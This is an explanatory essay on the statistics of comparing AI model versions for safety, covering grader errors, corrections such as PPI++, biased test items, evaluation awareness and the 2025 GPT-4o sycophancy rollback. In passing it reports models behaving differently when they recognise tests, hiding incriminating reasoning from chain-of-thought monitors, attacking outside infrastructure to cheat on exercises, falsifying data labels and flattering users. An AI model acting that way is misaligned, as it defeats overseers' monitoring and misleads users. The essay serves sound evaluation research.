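Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both have a true harm rate of 2%, and the grader detects 90% of the harmful answers from each. It also wrongly flags 1% of the incumbent's harmless answers and 2% of the candidate's. The observed harm rates are then 2.8% and 3.8%. With 2,500 independent items per version, this gap would be about two standard errors. With 20,000, it would be about 5.5, and the developer would be almost certain that the candidate was worse even though the true harm rates are equal.

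Grading mistakes that affect both versions equally distort the comparison less. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A grader with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would shrink a real difference by 11% but could not create one.

When harm is rare, false alarms matter more than misses because nearly all the answers are harmless. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, 146 of which people had marked as harmful. The grader flagged 303, and only 70 of those flags were correct. Its flags would therefore have given a harm rate of 6.1%, instead of the 2.9% given by the human labels.

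A grader's mistakes also depend on how a model writes. In the same comparison, 63 of the grader's 76 misses involved educational or explanatory framing. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, reports that human annotators checked 500 of its grader's verdicts and found 43 false alarms. In every one, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. Retraining can change how a model refuses, which can change the false-alarm rate.

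Grader errors could explain some of Claude Fable 5.1's extra failures on requests about illegal substances, where it tended to refuse and then give related practical detail. If the grader's false-alarm rate were about 1.7 percentage points higher for Fable 5.1 than for Claude Opus 5, that would be enough to explain the whole gap between them on single harmful requests. To check, people could grade a few hundred flagged answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. If false alarms explained the whole gap, the share of flags that were correct would be about a third lower for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic grades this test strictly, so some of these answers may break its rule while doing little harm. The grader would be right to flag those answers, and any disagreement would be about what the test should count.

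OpenAI's Codex comparison could be biased in favour of the new version. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. Assuming no false alarms, this would explain the whole fall from 73 serious flags to 34 only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI expects a monitor to catch from the actions alone, but more plausible for subtle deception. False alarms could matter too, since one per 2,000 tasks would produce 27 flags, and Astra received only 34.

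### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to comply with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The quantities being estimated must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

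Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of invalid measurement in which an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, but a grader puts the success rate at 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The grader is 80% accurate on both. It must therefore catch 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flag 16% of failed ones, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system. They also cite a real case in which two different graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding as harmful, a mistake the graders rarely made with other models.

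*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with more than 6,000 human labels and found similar differences between models. On direct harmful requests, one widely used grader correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, where guessing would score 50%. These figures make graders look worse than they usually are, because the sample contained only answers that another automated grader had flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

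Even with perfect grading, two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. A developer would make the same mistake by comparing an attack's success rate over 15 attempts on an old version with its rate over one attempt on a new version.

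The requests in a safety test may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A candidate that answered more of the acceptable questions would look less safe on such a test.

The choice of grader can greatly change a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when graded by a program that looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when graded by a language model with detailed instructions. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final answers contained no refusal but gave no help, because they just translated the request back into English.

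### Correcting the grader with human labels

If a developer knows the grader's two error rates, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example with observed rates of 2.8% and 3.8%, this gives 2% for both versions. In practice the developer has to estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from this human-graded sample. In one of its examples, with a much less accurate grader, it took about 200 human labels to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even with unlimited machine grading. An interval 10 points wide would be too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 2%.

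Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates:

1. Let the automated grader judge a large number of answers, N, and calculate the average verdict.
2. Have people judge a separate random sample of n answers, and run the automated grader on those as well.
3. On the human-graded sample, calculate the average of the automated verdict minus the human verdict. This is the grader's bias.
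4. Subtract the bias from the average in step 1.

The standard error of the result is √(σ²_d/n + σ²_g/N), where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the automated and human verdicts, and σ²_g is the variance of the automated verdicts. The human sample (size n) is much smaller than the automated sample (size N), so it usually determines the precision.

The next table applies this to the two equally safe versions, each with 20,000 machine-graded and 1,000 human-graded answers. The rates are expected values, and the standard errors are in percentage points.

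| Method | Incumbent | Standard error | Candidate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader only | 2.8% | 0.12 | 3.8% | 0.13 |
| Human labels only | 2.0% | 0.44 | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 0.48 |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | 0.30 | 2.0% | 0.34 |

Prediction-powered inference gives a less precise estimate for the candidate than ignoring the automated grader would. Only 2% of the answers are harmful, so the grader's 2% false-alarm rate adds more noise than the extra answers remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the automated grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With PPI++, the 95% interval for the difference between the versions is about ±0.9 points around zero. The uncorrected interval is only ±0.35 points, but it is centred on a one-point worsening that doesn't exist.

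To keep the benefits of pairing, the developer can have people grade both versions' answers to the same sample of items and apply the correction to the loss differentials. Chatzi and colleagues used the same approach to rank several models and found that rankings based only on a language model's judgements were often inconsistent with human preferences.

Humans have to label outputs from both versions. Reusing one version's labels for the other saves money, but it works only if the grader has the same error rates on both. If the developer in the example applied the incumbent's error rates to the candidate, the candidate's "corrected" harm rate would be 3.1%, and the false gap would grow from 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points.

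Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error when comparing two small models on biology questions. The Gemma model was really 4.8 points more accurate than the Qwen model, but an automated grader put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the lead as 14.9 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Fiedler concludes that when a grader is this poor, evaluators should weaken their claims instead of looking for the correction with the most favourable result. All these methods also treat human verdicts as the truth, although people disagree about borderline answers.

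### Items chosen because older versions failed them

OpenAI writes that it built its production benchmarks around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Its static jailbreak prompts came from attacker models that it instructed to defeat past GPT models. A new version has an advantage on tests like these even if it is no safer.

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 requests. The current version always fails on 500 of them, and the new version also always fails on 500, with 200 requests in both groups. The two versions are equally safe on this pool, but a test that uses only some of the requests could favor either version, depending on which requests the developer includes.

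| Requests in the test | Incumbent's harm rate | Candidate's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 that the incumbent fails | 100% | 40% |
| The 500 that the candidate fails | 40% | 100% |
| The 800 that either version fails | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A random 2,000, on average | 5% | 5% |

McNemar's test on the incumbent's 500 failures would count 300 disagreements, all in the candidate's favour. Rerunning the incumbent doesn't help, because its failures come from lasting weaknesses rather than bad luck on one run. Clustered standard errors and larger samples don't help either.

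A random sample avoids the bias because the developer chooses it without reference to either version. The 800 requests that at least one version fails are also a fair test, with far fewer easy items, but the developer has to run and grade both versions on the whole pool to find them. The developer can also have experts or an attacker program write difficult items without seeing answers from either version. If the items come from the failures of a third, older model, the test will tend to favour whichever version resembles that model less, which will often be the newer one.

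OpenAI acknowledges much of this. It cautions that error rates on its production benchmarks do not represent average traffic, and says that the older models' lower scores on the static jailbreaks are expected. It generated half of those jailbreak prompts with an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only those from the attackers it trained against. Astra still has an advantage over Sol on these prompts, because OpenAI describes all of them as designed to defeat earlier models.

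The same concern applies to a test in which a model could cheat on a hacking exercise by attacking nearby infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI developed this test after an incident involving earlier models on the same kind of exercise, so it targets a known weakness of the older generation. The result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that weakness, but weaker evidence that Astra has fewer weaknesses overall.

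Selecting difficult prompts can also make it hard to predict the direction of a change. Before releasing a new model, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used it to replay earlier conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, an online summary of the work, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with GPT-5.4. Predictions from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These figures cover one release and only the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

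The earlier turns of a replayed conversation contain an older model's replies, so the test can't show how the conversation would have developed if the candidate had been answering from the start. Outside evaluators also rarely have access to a company's conversations, but OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave "surprisingly accurate" predictions of real failure rates. Williams and colleagues consider such public data a useful starting point for outsiders, but not a substitute for representative traffic.

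### Versions that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are probably in a test, and they may behave differently as a result. If one version recognises tests more often than another, the difference in their scores reflects both how safe they are and how often they recognise tests.

Suppose two versions each give harmful answers 1% of the time when they recognise a test and 4% of the time when they don't. The current version recognises 20% of the test items as tests, and the candidate recognises 60%. Their observed harm rates are 3.4% and 2.2%, so the candidate looks about a third safer. In real use, if neither version mistakes the situation for a test, both have a harm rate of 4%.

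Researchers have evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

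Test recognition increased between OpenAI's two versions. In the Codex comparison, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test on 9.6% of tasks and Sol's on 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This doesn't seem to explain Astra's lower rate of serious flags. On tasks where neither version showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so this check removes only part of the possible bias.

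Apollo Research found higher rates in its own tests. At one reasoning setting, Astra said it recognised that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo's counts alone are overwhelming evidence that Astra falsified data labels less often than Sol. But because Astra often recognised the tests and the testing period was short, Apollo believes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

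Recognizing a test may make a model look more dangerous rather than safer. Astra attacked outside targets in simulated exercises, and the UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether the model did so partly because it had concluded that the exercises were not real. If so, the test would overstate the danger in real use. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recognition biases results in a particular direction and adjust for it.

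A paired comparison cannot detect this problem, because the two versions may interpret the same items differently. The developer can instead write each item in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and give both forms to both versions. It then calculates how much each version's harm rate changes between the forms and compares the changes. In the example, if neither version recognised the ordinary-use form as a test, the incumbent's rate would be 0.6 points lower on the test-like form and the candidate's 1.8 points lower. The difference of 1.2 points equals the false improvement. Estimating this difference as precisely as an ordinary comparison takes roughly twice as many items, because the estimate combines four sets of answers instead of two.

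The rewritten form must ask for the same thing and be equally difficult. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewrites in the style of real use, and control rewrites that should make no difference. The design detects only a response to the clues that the developer changed. If a version recognises both forms as tests equally often, its behaviour won't differ between them, and the developer could wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect. The same paper found that different ways of measuring recognition barely agreed, so a developer can't correct a harm rate using a single recognition score.

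Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. Simulating software tools is harder. In the Codex comparison, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, and a rate of 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart.

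### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

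OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good, and that the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

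None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

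A significance test needs a loss for each answer, and OpenAI had recorded none for sycophancy. A larger A/B test would not have helped either, because it measured approval through ratings, preferences and usage, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them. More users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update, which they probably did. The non-inferiority rule would also have missed the problem unless sycophancy had been on the list of harms to test. OpenAI could have noticed the omission by checking that each behaviour its own rules discourage had a release test.

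Testers might have detected the change easily by giving both versions a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, which could have shown a large rise in agreement. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, which gives testers a way to stop a release when they notice something nobody has measured.

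### Comparing the versions again after release

In a staged release, the developer can make a second comparison on real requests. It gives the candidate to a small, random share of users and keeps the rest on the incumbent. Random assignment matters because the traffic changes from week to week. If the developer instead compared the rates before and after the switch, it could mistake a change in users' requests for a change in the model.

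Rare harms can be measured with enough conversations. Suppose the current version gives a harmful answer in 100 of every million conversations. With a million conversations for each version, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 140 per million. These figures treat conversations as independent. In practice, the developer should assign each user to one version and cluster the analysis by user.

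Grader errors matter more at this scale. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 false flags to the 100 real cases in every million conversations. People would have to review the flagged conversations from both versions, and a sample of the others to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. A monitor also detects only the problems its designers specify, so user complaints and open-ended reading of transcripts remain useful.

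The second comparison exposes users to any harm the candidate causes, so the developer should complete the pre-release tests first, begin with a small share of users, and decide in advance what rise in harm would end the trial. With a statistical test that stays valid under repeated checking, the developer can stop the trial as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Such a trial works best for harms that appear quickly and can be reversed. Even one case of the model helping with a biological weapon could be too many, so for that harm the developer has to rely on the evidence it had before release.

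Usage data can also show which pre-release tests to trust. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of each kind of misbehaviour before looking at the usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A developer that records such forecasts for every release can score each test by the size of its errors and compare the tests using the Diebold–Mariano test, which was originally designed to compare forecasts. A firm conclusion may require many releases, because the errors for different kinds of misbehaviour in one release are likely to be correlated.
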